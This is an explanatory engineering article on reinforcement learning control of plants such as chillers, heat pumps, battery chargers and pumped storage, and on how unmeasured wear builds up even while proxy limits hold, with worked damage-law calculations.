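# Reinforcement learning control of equipment whose damage accumulates unseen

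## How a learning controller runs a plant, and what it cannot see

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by rewarding the results of its actions. The training can use a simulator, past records or the plant itself, and it produces a policy, which is a rule that turns measurements into actions. These policies now run cooling plants, heat pumps and at least one distillation column, and researchers are developing them for battery charging. Engineers hold them to limits on quantities that sensors measure, such as temperature, voltage or the level in a tank. But much of the damage this equipment can suffer, including corrosion and metal fatigue, builds up over months or years with no sensor to measure it.

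Battery charging is a small-scale example of how damage can accumulate unseen. *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging* (Yuan, Li and Zou, 2026) simulated a commercial 5 Ah lithium-ion cell from new until it had lost a fifth of its capacity. Conventional charging kept the cell within a fixed 4.13 V limit in every fast charge, but the cell still lost 0.907 Ah to lithium plating, in which metal deposits on the negative electrode instead of entering it. With the paper's RL policy, the cell lasted longer and had lost 0.889 Ah to plating by the end of its life, with the voltage under its 4.5 V hard limit. A laboratory can detect the conditions for plating as they arise by using an extra reference electrode inside the cell, but commercial batteries don't have one.

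### The control stack

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop, the basic unit of plant automation. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction, which an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries out. At this level the controller is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loop, which computes its output from the present error, the error summed over time and the rate at which the error is changing. The calculation does not include energy cost or wear. Loops can be nested, with one supplying the setpoint for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

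A supervisory layer above the loops chooses the setpoints. In most chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning in large buildings, this layer is a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations. It switches machines on and off and gives each one its targets. RL usually operates at this layer. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that DeepMind and Google ran at two real sites with the equipment maker Trane. The policy issued setpoints every five minutes, and the existing controllers tracked them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control returned to the Sequence of Operations when no available action was safe. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) uses a similar arrangement on a simulated industrial process with delayed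 effects. RL searches for good operating parameters, and a tuned PID controller applies them.

A supervisory policy can work in advisory mode, where it recommends actions and a person decides, or in closed loop, where its actions go to the equipment without anyone approving each one. (NIST uses "closed loop" more broadly, for any system whose output feeds back to its input.) The difference matters to whoever has to approve the controller. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, lists examples of AI use at each level of a plant. Those at the operational levels are mostly anomaly detection, maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators, so a closed-loop policy goes further than most of them.

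Interlocks sit beneath the whole stack and trip equipment whatever the controller commands. Summers writes in *The evolution of plant automation* that this fixed safety system protects people, the environment and assets, and is separate from the basic control system. The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, requires the two systems to be independent. *Engineering 101*, a guide from the engineering consultancy E2G, points out that if they share a sensor or valve, its failure can disable both at once.

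The building management system in the chiller trials also checked each action for safety and could alter it before it reached the equipment. This check is useful, but it is software inside the control system and not strictly an interlock. The action the machine received may therefore differ from the one the policy chose, and anyone reconstructing wear from the logs needs the action received. An interlock needs a measurement to act on, so it will stop a compressor on high pressure but not for pipework corrosion that no sensor measures.

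### Why operators try RL

A PID loop corrects an error after it appears. Model predictive control (MPC), the other conventional choice, uses an explicit model of the plant to optimise a sequence of future actions, applies the first one and then repeats the process. According to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), MPC runs into trouble when choices are discrete (this pump or that one), uncertainty is hard to formulate, or the plant is strongly nonlinear. For Luo and colleagues, the obstacle was more practical, because MPC would have required somebody to build, validate and maintain a detailed physics model for every building.

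RL moves most of that work into training. Once trained, the charging policy of Yuan and colleagues is a small neural network that maps three numbers to a current every 20 seconds. Not all RL controllers save computation this way. The chiller policy sampled about 100,000 candidate actions at each step and scored them with learned predictors. RL can also still require a plant model. Yuan and colleagues trained their policy on an electrochemical simulation, so any errors in how it models ageing carry over into the policy.

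RL appeals to plant operators because it can save energy and money. In three-month trials at two sites, the chiller policy used about 9% less energy than Trane's own rule-based controllers at one and 13% less at the other. However, Bloor and colleagues note that standard RL formulations do not by themselves guarantee closed-loop stability or setpoint tracking without a lasting offset, both of which process engineers expect from classical controllers. Much current work therefore combines RL with classical controllers, for example by training a policy to tune PID loops or by building the PID structure into the policy itself.

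### The decision problem

RL has its own vocabulary, and the chiller trials supply an example of nearly every term.

| Term | Meaning | In the trials of Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the plant that bears on what happens next | Never fully available; it includes, for example, the scale inside a heat exchanger |
| Observation | What the sensors report at one step | 50 values every five minutes: temperatures, flow rates, on/off status |
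| Action | What the policy sets | 12 values: setpoints and equipment switches |
| Reward | The score for one step; training seeks a high total | Minus the energy used in those five minutes |
| Discount factor (γ) | A weight from 0 to 1; a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k as much as one now | Not used: a fixed look-ahead window took its place, as easier for facility managers to understand |
| Constraint | A limit the policy must respect | 59 limits on actions, 24 on later sensor readings |

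A discount factor γ gives the objective an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Yuan and colleagues use γ = 0.995, so the horizon is about 200 steps of 20 seconds each, or a little over an hour.

Of the two groups of constraints in the table, a policy is certain to keep only the limits on actions, such as a lowest permitted water temperature setpoint, because the software excludes forbidden actions from its choices. Keeping a limit on a future reading depends on a forecast. The chiller policy discarded any candidate action whose predicted reading, plus a margin for the predictors' uncertainty, exceeded the limit. The actual reading could still exceed the limit if the predictions were wrong, and Luo and colleagues accepted a small amount of violation. The old rule-based controller also sometimes broke these limits.

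In its standard form the constrained problem gives each step a cost c(t) as well as a reward r(t), and asks for the policy that does this:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r(t) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γ^t c(t) ] ≤ C

Here E is the average over everything random in the plant and the weather, and C is the ceiling on total cost. One could instead subtract the cost from the reward and drop the ceiling. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, keep reward and cost separate because balancing them in a single reward is difficult. Luo and colleagues had the same difficulty on site, where they found it very hard to get anyone to name a penalty for breaking a limit. Yuan and colleagues do both, with a voltage penalty in the reward and a separate hard limit that ends the charge.

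Because the constraint applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it by staying within the limits in most runs and violating them badly in a few. Bloor and colleagues therefore judge constraints of this type insufficient for most engineering systems. They instead require the state to lie in the allowed region with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. This is stricter, but with five-minute steps, δ = 0.01 still permits an average of nearly three steps a day outside the region.

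All of this assumes that the policy receives the true state. Real plants supply only observations, and the problem becomes partially observed. Its objective and constraint stay as they were, but the policy now has to act on the history:

h(t) = ( o(0), a(0), o(1), a(1), …, a(t−1), o(t) )

where o is an observation and a an action. From the history one can in principle compute a belief, a probability for each state the plant might be in, and choose the action from that. In practice many controllers take the latest readings and treat them as the state. Luo and colleagues say so openly in a footnote, and add that most applications do the same.

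A common compromise is to keep a window of recent history. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove how much this loses. For a window of l past steps, the error in the expected reward or cost is at most

2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

where κ is the share of any disagreement between two beliefs that each new action and reading is sure to remove. The proof needs κ to be above zero, so that the distant past fades in importance. Damage that leaves no trace in the readings breaks this assumption. Suppose two plants show identical readings this month, but one of them ran hard all last winter. Their damage differs, and no later reading narrows the difference. With κ at zero the bound no longer shrinks, however long the window. Some damage does leave a trace (a fouled chiller uses more power for the same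 cooling), and then history helps, to the extent that one can tell the trace from the weather and from drifting sensors.

### Hidden damage and proxy constraints

Hidden damage is lasting harm to equipment, product or people that no routine sensor measures while it builds up. Each hour of operation can add to it, and no change of setpoint reverses it, though maintenance sometimes can. Luo and colleagues report that mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months to years, and that cleaning the heat exchanger restores efficiency at once. Cleaning does not replace metal lost to corrosion.

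The third property, the absence of routine measurement, is a matter of degree. A battery management system estimates the cell's state of health (SoH), its present capacity as a share of its capacity when new. In the opening example, plating took 0.907 Ah over 902 equivalent full cycles (the total charge delivered over the cell's life, divided by its nominal capacity), or about 1 mAh per cycle. Yuan and colleagues add 2% noise to the SoH estimate, a level they consider representative. For this cell, 2% of capacity is about 100 mAh, so the typical error in a single estimate is as large as the loss to plating over a hundred full cycles. Filtering many estimates reduces the error, but the estimate still gives only the total capacity loss and does not separate plating from other causes.

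With D(t) for the damage so far, the definition becomes

D(t+1) = D(t) + d(s(t), a(t)),  with d ≥ 0

where d is the damage that one step adds, given the state s and the action a. Between repairs D can only stay level or rise. The controller, meanwhile, works under a limit on some observed variable y:

y(t) ≤ y_max  at every step

Such a limit is a proxy constraint when it stands in for a limit on hidden damage, as the 4.13 V boundary does in the charging example.

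Keeping y below y_max and keeping D below a tolerable total are separate conditions, connected only by d. At best, d depends only on y and rises with it. The limit then caps the damage per step at d(y_max), but the total over T steps can still reach T × d(y_max). If d also depends on something y does not capture, such as the age of the cell, the limit may not cap even the damage per step. Conversely, a short excursion above y_max can add almost nothing to D.

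Some proxy constraints concern running time. The chiller plants had a rule about sharing operation among the machines over several weeks, which was probably the constraint most closely related to wear. The rule governed the order in which chillers start and stop. Luo and colleagues left that order out of the policy's control because its timescale was too different from that of the other decisions.

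An engineer can limit damage directly in the constrained problem by setting the cost c(t) equal to d and the ceiling C equal to a damage budget, the amount of damage still allowed before the end of a planned life or inspection interval. The costs must then be added up without discounting, as in the version Hogewind and colleagues use, because discounting would give damage in later years almost no weight. The engineer also needs a damage law, a formula that gives d from the operating conditions, and the plant's routine sensors cannot supply one on their own.

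## Finding out what wears out and how fast

Before choosing a damage law, an engineer has to know which parts fail and how. The usual starting point is a list with one row for each way of failing. Each row gives what drives the damage, how long it takes to matter, which routine measurements bear on it, and which inspection would reveal it. The table gives this list for a heat pump that heats a building with hot water.

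| Failure | Driver | Timescale | Routine measurements | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor bearings wear | Starts, above all soon after a stop | Years to decades | On/off status, motor power | Oil sample, checked for metal particles |
| Motor insulation breaks down | Winding temperature | Years to decades | Motor current, sometimes winding temperature | Insulation-resistance test |
| Solder joints in the power electronics crack | Size and number of temperature swings | Years | Heat-sink temperature | X-ray or microscope |
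| Contacts on circuit boards corrode | Relative humidity and temperature | Months to years | Often only the outdoor weather | Opening the casing and looking |
| Scale builds up in the heat exchanger | Water hardness, surface temperature | Months to years | Water temperatures, flow, power | Opening the exchanger |

The timescales are rough. For a real unit, the list should start from the manufacturer's manual and the record of parts technicians have replaced.

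Only the scale shows clearly in the routine readings, as it does in a chiller. For the other failures, the sensors at best measure what causes the damage. Winding temperature, for instance, indicates how fast the insulation is ageing but not how much life it has left.

The drivers also show which rows the policy can affect. A policy that sets the water temperature and switches the compressor will change the number of starts, the winding temperature and the temperature swings in the electronics. It cannot change the hardness of the water, though hotter water does deposit scale faster. If nobody can carry out the inspection for a row, nobody will be able to check that row's damage law in service either, and whoever approves the controller should know this.

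Each row also needs a definition of failure. Wear often has no obvious end point, so engineers set a threshold D₀ and count the unit as failed when its damage D(t) first reaches D₀. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, give the example of a telecommunications laser that counts as failed once it needs 10% more current to produce the same light. They warn that different thresholds, applied to the same damage histories, can give very different lifetime distributions.

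### Temperature and humidity

Most chemical ageing speeds up with heat. The Arrhenius relationship gives the rate R of a simple reaction as

R(T) = A × exp( −E / (kT) )

where T is the absolute temperature in kelvin (°C + 273.15), E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV/K) and A is a constant of the material. Dividing the rate at the operating temperature T by the rate at a reference temperature T₀ removes A and leaves the acceleration factor:

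AF = exp[ (E/k) × (1/T₀ − 1/T) ]

If AF is 2, an hour at T ages the part as much as two hours at T₀. A time step of length Δt therefore uses up a fraction AF × Δt / L₀ of the part's life, where L₀ is its life at T₀.

The acceleration factor is sensitive to the activation energy, E. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a proposed test at 120 °C of an adhesive-bonded power element meant for use at 50 °C. Experience with the product put E between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, which gives acceleration factors from 12.9 to 46.4. A thousand hours of testing could therefore represent anywhere from a year and a half to more than five years of use.

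A policy usually changes the temperature much less than a test does. Between 40 °C and 50 °C, the same range of E gives factors of only 1.6 to 2.0. An engineer can therefore compare ageing under two policies fairly well even when E is too uncertain to predict the part's life.

The damage has to be added up step by step, because the average temperature is not enough to calculate it. With E at 0.5 eV, a part that spends half its time at 40 °C and half at 60 °C ages about 14% faster than one held at 50 °C.

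The formula assumes that a single step controls the speed of the whole process. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that is impossible to verify completely in most applications. It fails when two reactions with different activation energies run side by side. The reaction with the higher activation energy tends to dominate in a hot test and the other in cooler normal use, so extrapolating from the test overestimates the equipment's life. The formula also predicts the wrong direction for the effect of temperature on some kinds of damage, such as lithium plating, which gets worse in the cold.

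Corrosion also depends on moisture. Peck's relationship multiplies the Arrhenius factor by a power of the relative humidity RH:

AF = (RH/RH₀)^n × exp[ (E/k) × (1/T₀ − 1/T) ]

where RH₀ is the reference humidity and n is a constant fitted to data. For their study of disk failures, Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters*, used an exponential, exp[ b × (RH − RH₀) ], in place of the power, with RH in percent. Their value of b, fitted to field failures, was 0.0652. With n at about 3.2, the power form matches the exponential for a rise from 40% to 60% humidity, as both multiply the corrosion rate by 3.7. For a further rise from 60% to 90%, however, the power form gives another factor of 3.7 and the exponential gives 7.1. Data from moderately humid conditions cannot settle which form is right for very humid ones.

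Both versions treat temperature and humidity as independent, so a given change in one multiplies the rate by the same factor whatever the level of the other. Adding an interaction term is risky. Escobar and Meeker report a case with temperature and electric current where such a term improved the fit to the test data but predicted a shorter life in normal use than in the harsher test. The two drivers are also physically linked. Warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, so a higher air temperature setpoint can speed up heat-driven damage and slow moisture-driven damage.

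### Temperature swings and repeated loads

Metal under a repeated load fails after a number of cycles that depends on the size of the load. Test laboratories record this as an S–N curve, where N(S) is the number of cycles to failure at load amplitude S. The simplest version is Basquin's model, which *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (2023) describes as a straight line on logarithmic axes:

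N(S) = C × S^(−α)

Here C and α are constants of the material. Temperature swings strain a part by making it expand and contract, and the usual formula, the Coffin–Manson relationship, has the same shape:

N = δ / (ΔT)^β

where ΔT is the range of the swing, and δ and β depend on the material and the test. Escobar and Meeker cite a β of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic that encloses integrated circuits. Halving the swing thus multiplies the life by 4 for those metals and by 32 for the plastic. The formula can fail if the swings are too small to do any damage, if the peak temperature is high enough to matter in itself, or if the cycles come so fast that heat builds up.

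Real equipment experiences a mixture of loads. The Palmgren–Miner rule adds up the share of life that each one uses:

D = Σ nᵢ / Nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of cycles at load level i, and Nᵢ is the number that would cause failure if every cycle were at that level. The part fails when D reaches 1. Palmgren proposed the rule for ball bearings in 1924 without deriving it, and Miner later supplied a derivation. It remains by far the most used rule in fatigue design, according to *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019).

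Rainflow counting is the standard way to find cycles in an irregular load record, where they are not obvious. *Online estimation of driving events and fatigue damage on vehicles* (2016) uses Rychlik's definition, which pairs each peak with a trough. One candidate for the trough is the lowest load between the peak and the last time the load was higher, or the start of the record if it never was. The other is the lowest load between the peak and the next time the load is higher, or the end of the record if it never is. The higher of these two values is the trough, and the cycle's range is the peak minus the trough.

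Suppose a part goes from 20 °C to 80, down to 50, up to 70 and back to 20. Rainflow counting pairs the peak at 70 with 50, the higher of the lows on either side, which gives a cycle of 20 degrees. It pairs the peak at 80 with 20, which gives a cycle of 60 degrees. A simpler method counts each rise or fall as half a cycle, with ranges of 60, 30, 20 and 50 degrees. With β at 5, the simpler method gives a damage estimate 28% lower than rainflow counting, because it splits the overall fall from 80 to 20 into smaller swings.

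Rainflow counting is awkward for RL because the damage from a fall in temperature depends on a peak that may have occurred hours earlier, so the latest readings and action are not enough to calculate it. To write it as a one-step damage d(s, a), the designer has to include in the state the earlier peaks and troughs that could still form part of a larger cycle.

The Palmgren–Miner sum does not depend on the order of the load cycles, and rainflow counting also discards that order, as *Probabilistic characterization of the effect of transient stochastic loads* (2020) notes. In real metal the order can matter, because a heavy load may start a crack that lighter loads then extend. *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control* (2014) says that order effects might contribute significantly to the damage. *A non-linear damage accumulation fatigue model for predicting strain life*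 (2012) compares the Palmgren–Miner rule with tests on stainless steel and aluminium. The rule predicted too long a life in some tests, by "an order of 2 or 3" (probably meaning a factor), and agreed well with others. A new policy can change the order of the loads as well as their size, so the rule may not work under the new policy even if it worked under the old one.

Nominally identical parts also differ in how long they last. If the S–N curve gives the median life, half of the parts have failed by the time D reaches 1. Engineers have long read the curve this way for constant loads, and *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* proves that, under certain assumptions, this interpretation holds for any sequence of loads. An operator who can accept one failure in a hundred should therefore use the curve that gives the life by which 1% of parts fail.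 As *Survival probability of structures under fatigue* (2024) explains, this approach treats the loads as known and the initial state of each part as the only source of randomness.

### Counting starts: a compressor example

When a compressor starts, refrigerant has already migrated, and oil still has to return and pressures have to settle. In the simplest damage law, each start uses up the same fraction of the compressor's life, 1/N, where N is the rated number of starts.

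Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, a simulation study of heat-pump control, assume about 150,000 rated starts and a replacement cost of about €2,000, or €0.0133 per start. They give no source for the rating. One of their RL policies started the compressor 4.29 times a day, against 1.07 for the conventional controller. Four times as many starts may sound alarming, but the rating would last a long time:

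150,000 / (4.29 × 365) ≈ 96 years

Something else will have ended the heat pump's life well before then. In money, the wear comes to about €21 a year.

At six starts an hour, the result is very different:

150,000 / (6 × 24 × 365) ≈ 2.9 years

A policy that acted every five minutes, like the one in the chiller trials, could reach this rate by switching the compressor on and off at alternate steps. The heat-pump study used 15-minute steps, which allow at most two starts an hour. At that rate, the compressor would reach its rated number of starts in about eight and a half years. To stay within the rating for 20 years, it can average at most about 20 starts a day.

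This division takes a minute, and the engineer should do it before adding a start penalty to the controller, because a penalty for damage that cannot matter only adds a weight to tune. The engineer should use both the rate the policy is likely to produce and the highest rate its time step allows, since training may lead to frequent switching that nobody expected. At 4.29 starts a day, the conclusion holds even if the rating is too high, because the number of starts the equipment can actually withstand would have to be almost five times lower than rated before starts limited a 20-year life.

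The main weakness is that every start gets the same penalty. A restart before the oil has returned probably does more harm than one after a long run, and Ahmed and colleagues add an extra penalty for starts less than an hour apart. Counting starts also leaves out the wear between them. Escobar and Meeker note that some products deteriorate on standby, and that certain parts of copying machines last for more cycles when the machine prints faster.

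### Where the parameters come from

A part built to last 15 years is unlikely to fail in a test of a few months under normal conditions, so manufacturers use accelerated ageing. The simplest way is to run the product more often. In an example from Escobar and Meeker, a washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week, but about 10 months at 112 loads a week. For chemical ageing, testers raise the temperature, humidity or voltage and extrapolate the results to normal use.

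Escobar and Meeker describe tests of an electronic device meant for use at 10 °C. At 80 °C, 14 of 15 units failed, and at 40 °C, 10 of 100 failed. None of the 30 units tested at 10 °C failed, so the estimate of the device's life in use depends heavily on the assumed Arrhenius line. Harsh conditions can also cause failures that would never occur in service. In a test of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current. Engineers at first included those results and calculated physically impossible lifetimes. Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable and much larger ones mostly "figments of the imagination".

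The choice of formula can affect an estimate of lifetime more than the scatter in the data does. For one set of springs, analysts estimated that a tenth would fail by 900 million cycles when the formula used the logarithm of the compression distance, but by 84 million when it used the distance itself. The logarithm fitted the data better, but not by enough to rule out using the distance itself.

Where inspectors can measure the damage as it grows, engineers do not have to wait for failures. Clark and colleagues recommend what they call a general path model for most cases:

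yᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(t) + εᵢ(t)

Here yᵢ(t) is the measured damage of unit i at time t, Dᵢ(t) is its true damage and εᵢ(t) is the measurement error. Each unit has its own parameters, such as a wear rate, drawn from a distribution for the whole population. The fit estimates how fast a typical unit wears and how much units differ. Estimating the differences requires repeated measurements on the same unit. If the measurement destroys the unit, as when a tester pulls a glued joint apart, each unit gives only one reading, and the analyst cannot separate differences between units from measurement error.

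The main alternative is to model damage as a random process. In a gamma process every increment is positive, which suits damage that cannot heal, while a Wiener process also allows apparent recoveries. Clark and colleagues find these models harder to use when operating conditions vary over time. This is a serious drawback for RL, where conditions can change every few minutes. A path model can handle them by adding up the effect of each driver:

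D(t) = D(0) + Σⱼ ∫ fⱼ( xⱼ(τ) ) dτ

where the integral runs from 0 to t, xⱼ(τ) is the level of driver j at time τ, and fⱼ is the rate of damage it causes. This is the continuous version of the step-by-step sum in the previous section. One study fitted it to 36 coated specimens exposed outdoors in Maryland, using sensor records of ultraviolet dose, temperature and humidity. A plant operator with sensor logs and occasional inspections could do the same, though simply adding the drivers again assumes that they do not interact.

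For some damage, the rate also depends on the damage already done. Under the Paris rule for fatigue cracks,

dD/dt = θ₁ × ( x√(πD) )^θ₂

where D is the crack length, x is proportional to the applied stress, and θ₁ and θ₂ are constants that Clark and colleagues fit separately for each specimen. The same stress extends a long crack faster than a short one. To know what an hour of hard running will cost, the engineer therefore needs the present crack length, and usually only an inspection can supply it.

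Fleet failure records come from real service, so using them avoids extrapolating from a harsh test. Manousakis and colleagues obtained a humidity coefficient b of 0.0455 from laboratory measurements of copper corrosion and fitted a value of 0.0652 to disk failures at one data centre. A rise from 30% to 70% humidity speeds up corrosion about 6 times under the laboratory value and about 14 times under the field value. The field model predicted an annual failure rate of 3.04% for other groups of disks at the site, close to the actual rate of 3.18%, but all the disks had shared the same building and weather.

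An operator can use a unit's inspection history to adapt a general wear law to that unit. Clark and colleagues describe a study of Florida roads that started from the wear of all the road sections, then updated the forecast for each section with its annual inspections. In the two sections they show, the inspections narrowed the range of predicted remaining life. An operator could likewise treat a manufacturer's rating as a first estimate and update it after each inspection.

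*Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications* (Jarosz, Zagorowska and Baranowski, 2025) compares many other methods of modelling wear. Regression is fast and easy to interpret but needs strong assumptions. Markov models, which describe wear as jumps between a few states of health, predict well in the short term but less well in the long term. Deep learning can predict very well with enough data, but its results are hard to interpret. The survey lists missing data, uncertainty and changes in operating conditions among the open problems.

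The shortage of data is hard to avoid because well-maintained equipment seldom fails. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that compensate with physical knowledge, for example by training a model so that its predicted damage never decreases. Another method, virtual sensing, uses a physical model to estimate an unmeasured quantity from measured ones, but the review lists limited transfer between operating regimes among the method's weaknesses. The limited transfer matters for RL because the available records come from the old controller. If that controller never let the water exceed 50 °C, its records contain no direct evidence about wear at 60 °C, and a policy trained to save money may well heat the water that far.

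Escobar and Meeker advise testing how much the answer changes when the uncertain inputs change. For a new controller, the engineer can compute the damage from the temperatures, swings and starts that the policy produces in simulation, using first the most favourable plausible parameters and then the least favourable. If the part outlasts its planned life in both cases, the damage law is good enough for the decision. If it lasts only with the favourable values, an early inspection will probably be more useful than a more elaborate model.

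## How a controller can respect every limit and still cause damage

A controller can stay within every limit and still wear equipment out faster than the controller it replaced. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Park and Kim, 2026) reports an example from a simulated plant that stores electricity by pumping water uphill. The conventional controller ran the pump at a fixed speed and regulated its power by moving the guide vanes, which control the flow of water. The researchers added an RL policy that could also change the speed. They rewarded it for delivering the power promised to the grid and did not include damage in the reward. Every controller had to obey the same limit on how fast the vanes could move. When demand changed sharply, the RL policy cut the average error in delivered power from 1.16 MW to 0.29 MW,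 but it raised the paper's damage index by about a fifth.

The index is a weighted sum of changes in power, vane movement, and the efficiency lost when the pump runs above or below its best speed. Nobody measured actual damage, and each test covered one simulated hour. Still, the part of the index due to changes in power and vane movement rose by about 55%, probably because the policy made more corrections to achieve its accuracy. The limit allows the vanes to move by up to 0.4% of their range each second. A controller that moved them back and forth at that speed all day would stay within the limit while putting them through the equivalent of 346 full strokes.

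The vane limit restricts each moment and leaves the total free. Limits can fail for other reasons too, and each leaves different traces.

| Problem | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The limit is on the wrong variable | Inspections find damage that follows some other variable, such as humidity or starts |
| The limit caps each moment but not the total | No violations, but running totals of hours, starts or movement rise faster than before |
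| The old controller seldom came near the limit | The new controller spends most of its time in a range where the old one spent very little |
| The equipment or a sensor has aged | The readings look the same as in earlier years, but inspections find faster damage, or readings jump after recalibration |
| The controller looks ahead too briefly | Savings appear at once, and efficiency or capacity declines over the following months |
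| The damage estimate is noisy or open to gaming | Estimated damage falls, but inspections find no improvement |

An engineer can use ordinary logs to check running totals and time spent near the limit in the first days of a trial. Most of the other signs depend on inspections or slow trends, so they may take months or years to appear.

### The wrong variable or the wrong total

A temperature limit does not protect against damage that depends on humidity or on the number of starts. In a data centre, disks can corrode faster at humidities inside the permitted range. Training can make the problem worse, because a policy may learn to satisfy one limit by changing something that no limit covers. When a compressor's motor is close to its temperature limit, for example, the policy could cool it by stopping the compressor for one step, which adds another start.

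Missing limits are likely in practice. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but found it very hard to list all the rules in advance, which they had never had to write down so precisely. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints can stop a policy from exploiting a badly chosen reward, but that someone then has to choose the right ones.

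A limit on the right variable can still permit too much total damage. Some limits do cap the total. In the chiller trials, a machine could switch on and off at most once every two hours, or 4,380 times a year, and an engineer can compare that number with the rated number of starts. A temperature limit is enough on its own only if the equipment can survive running at that temperature continuously for its planned life.

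### Running near the limit all day

Many limits have worked well because the old controller seldom came near them. The following numbers are an illustration, not data from a real plant. Suppose the temperature limit is 40 °C and the damage rate doubles with every 10 °C. (Between 30 °C and 40 °C, this corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.57 eV.) The old controller runs at 30 °C for 23 hours a day and at 40 °C for one hour. The new one saves energy by holding 39.5 °C all day. If an hour at 40 °C counts as one unit of damage, the daily totals are:

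old controller: 23 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 12.5

new controller: 24 × 2^(−0.05) ≈ 23.2

Neither controller breaks the limit, but the new one does about 1.85 times the damage. A part that would have lasted 20 years under the old controller lasts less than 11. With a steeper damage law, in which the rate doubles every 5 °C, the new controller does 3.3 times the damage.

The old controller's good record is weak evidence that the new one is safe. Ten years of trouble-free service include only 3,650 hours at 40 °C, and the new controller spends that long near the limit in five months. A controller that held a constant temperature would have to run at about 30.6 °C to do no more damage than the old one, so lowering the limit by a degree or two would not solve the problem.

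A trained policy is likely to behave like this whenever operation costs less closer to the limit. If energy use falls steadily as the temperature rises, the permitted temperature that uses the least energy is the limit itself, less any margin the software keeps. In the chiller trials, the margin was proportional to the disagreement among the neural networks that predicted the readings. Luo and colleagues retrained these networks daily on a growing dataset. If more data brings the predictions closer together, the margin shrinks, and the policy can run the equipment closer to the limit without anyone changing a setting.

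People may also relax the limits. When Luo and colleagues compared the policy's decisions with the old controller's, they found several times that the old controller had taken actions the policy's constraints ruled out, so they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. Trane knows its equipment, and the changes may well have been harmless. But if the old controller occasionally crossed a limit without trouble, that shows only that the equipment can tolerate occasional crossings. Before relaxing a limit, an engineer should find out how many hours the old controller spent beyond it.

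### Limits that go out of date

A limit chosen for new equipment may be wrong for old equipment. For example, the charging voltage that corresponds to a given risk of lithium plating changes as a cell ages, so Yuan and colleagues adjust their voltage penalty to match.

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, uses a simple model of a body or machine that wears as it works:

M(t+1) = M(t) − d(a, M) / κ

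Here M is the unit's remaining integrity, a is the work it does and κ is its resistance to wear. The wear d also depends on M, and in the simulations of gradual wear it speeds up as the unit degrades, like the growth of a fatigue crack. If the wear rate rises in proportion to the damage already done and has doubled by the time the unit fails, the unit lasts only 69% as long as it would at its initial wear rate.

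The resistance κ also differs from one unit to another. Maass proves that, under the model's assumptions, a controller cannot learn κ from safe operation, because any trial that would reveal it also wears the unit. The controller in this model has only a rough signal of its own condition, but plant operators can open the equipment and measure it. If they never do, a limit that suits the average unit may be too lenient for a weak one.

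Sensors also age. Luo and colleagues describe chiller temperature sensors that drifted out of calibration, and whose readings jumped by a large amount when someone recalibrated them. Suppose the sensor in the 40 °C example reads one degree low, and another kind of damage begins at 40.2 °C. The old controller would cause that damage for one hour a day, and the new one would cause it all day. The old controller avoided most of the harm from such errors because it ran well below the limit most of the time.

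### Looking ahead too briefly

The damage takes years to matter in both cases, but the policies' effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ) steps, are far shorter. The charging policy of Yuan and colleagues has a horizon of about 67 minutes. Ahmed and colleagues use γ = 0.99 with 15-minute steps, so their heat-pump policies have a horizon of 100 steps, or about 25 hours.

| Controller | Time step | Look-ahead | Weight of a cost one day later |
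|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump (Ahmed and colleagues) | 15 minutes | 25 hours | 0.38 |
| Battery charging (Yuan and colleagues) | 20 seconds | 67 minutes | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pumped storage (Kwon and colleagues) | 1 second | 100 seconds | Practically zero |
| Chiller plant (Luo and colleagues) | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, as a fixed window | Zero |

Even with the heat pump's discount factor, a cost one week away is weighted by only about 0.001. If an action saves €1 of energy now but leads to a €100 repair in a month, the discounted repair counts for far less than a cent, so the policy will choose the saving. Accounting for costs ten years ahead in 15-minute steps would require a γ of about 0.999997. Training would then be very difficult, because the effect of any one action would be hard to detect among some 350,000 later steps.

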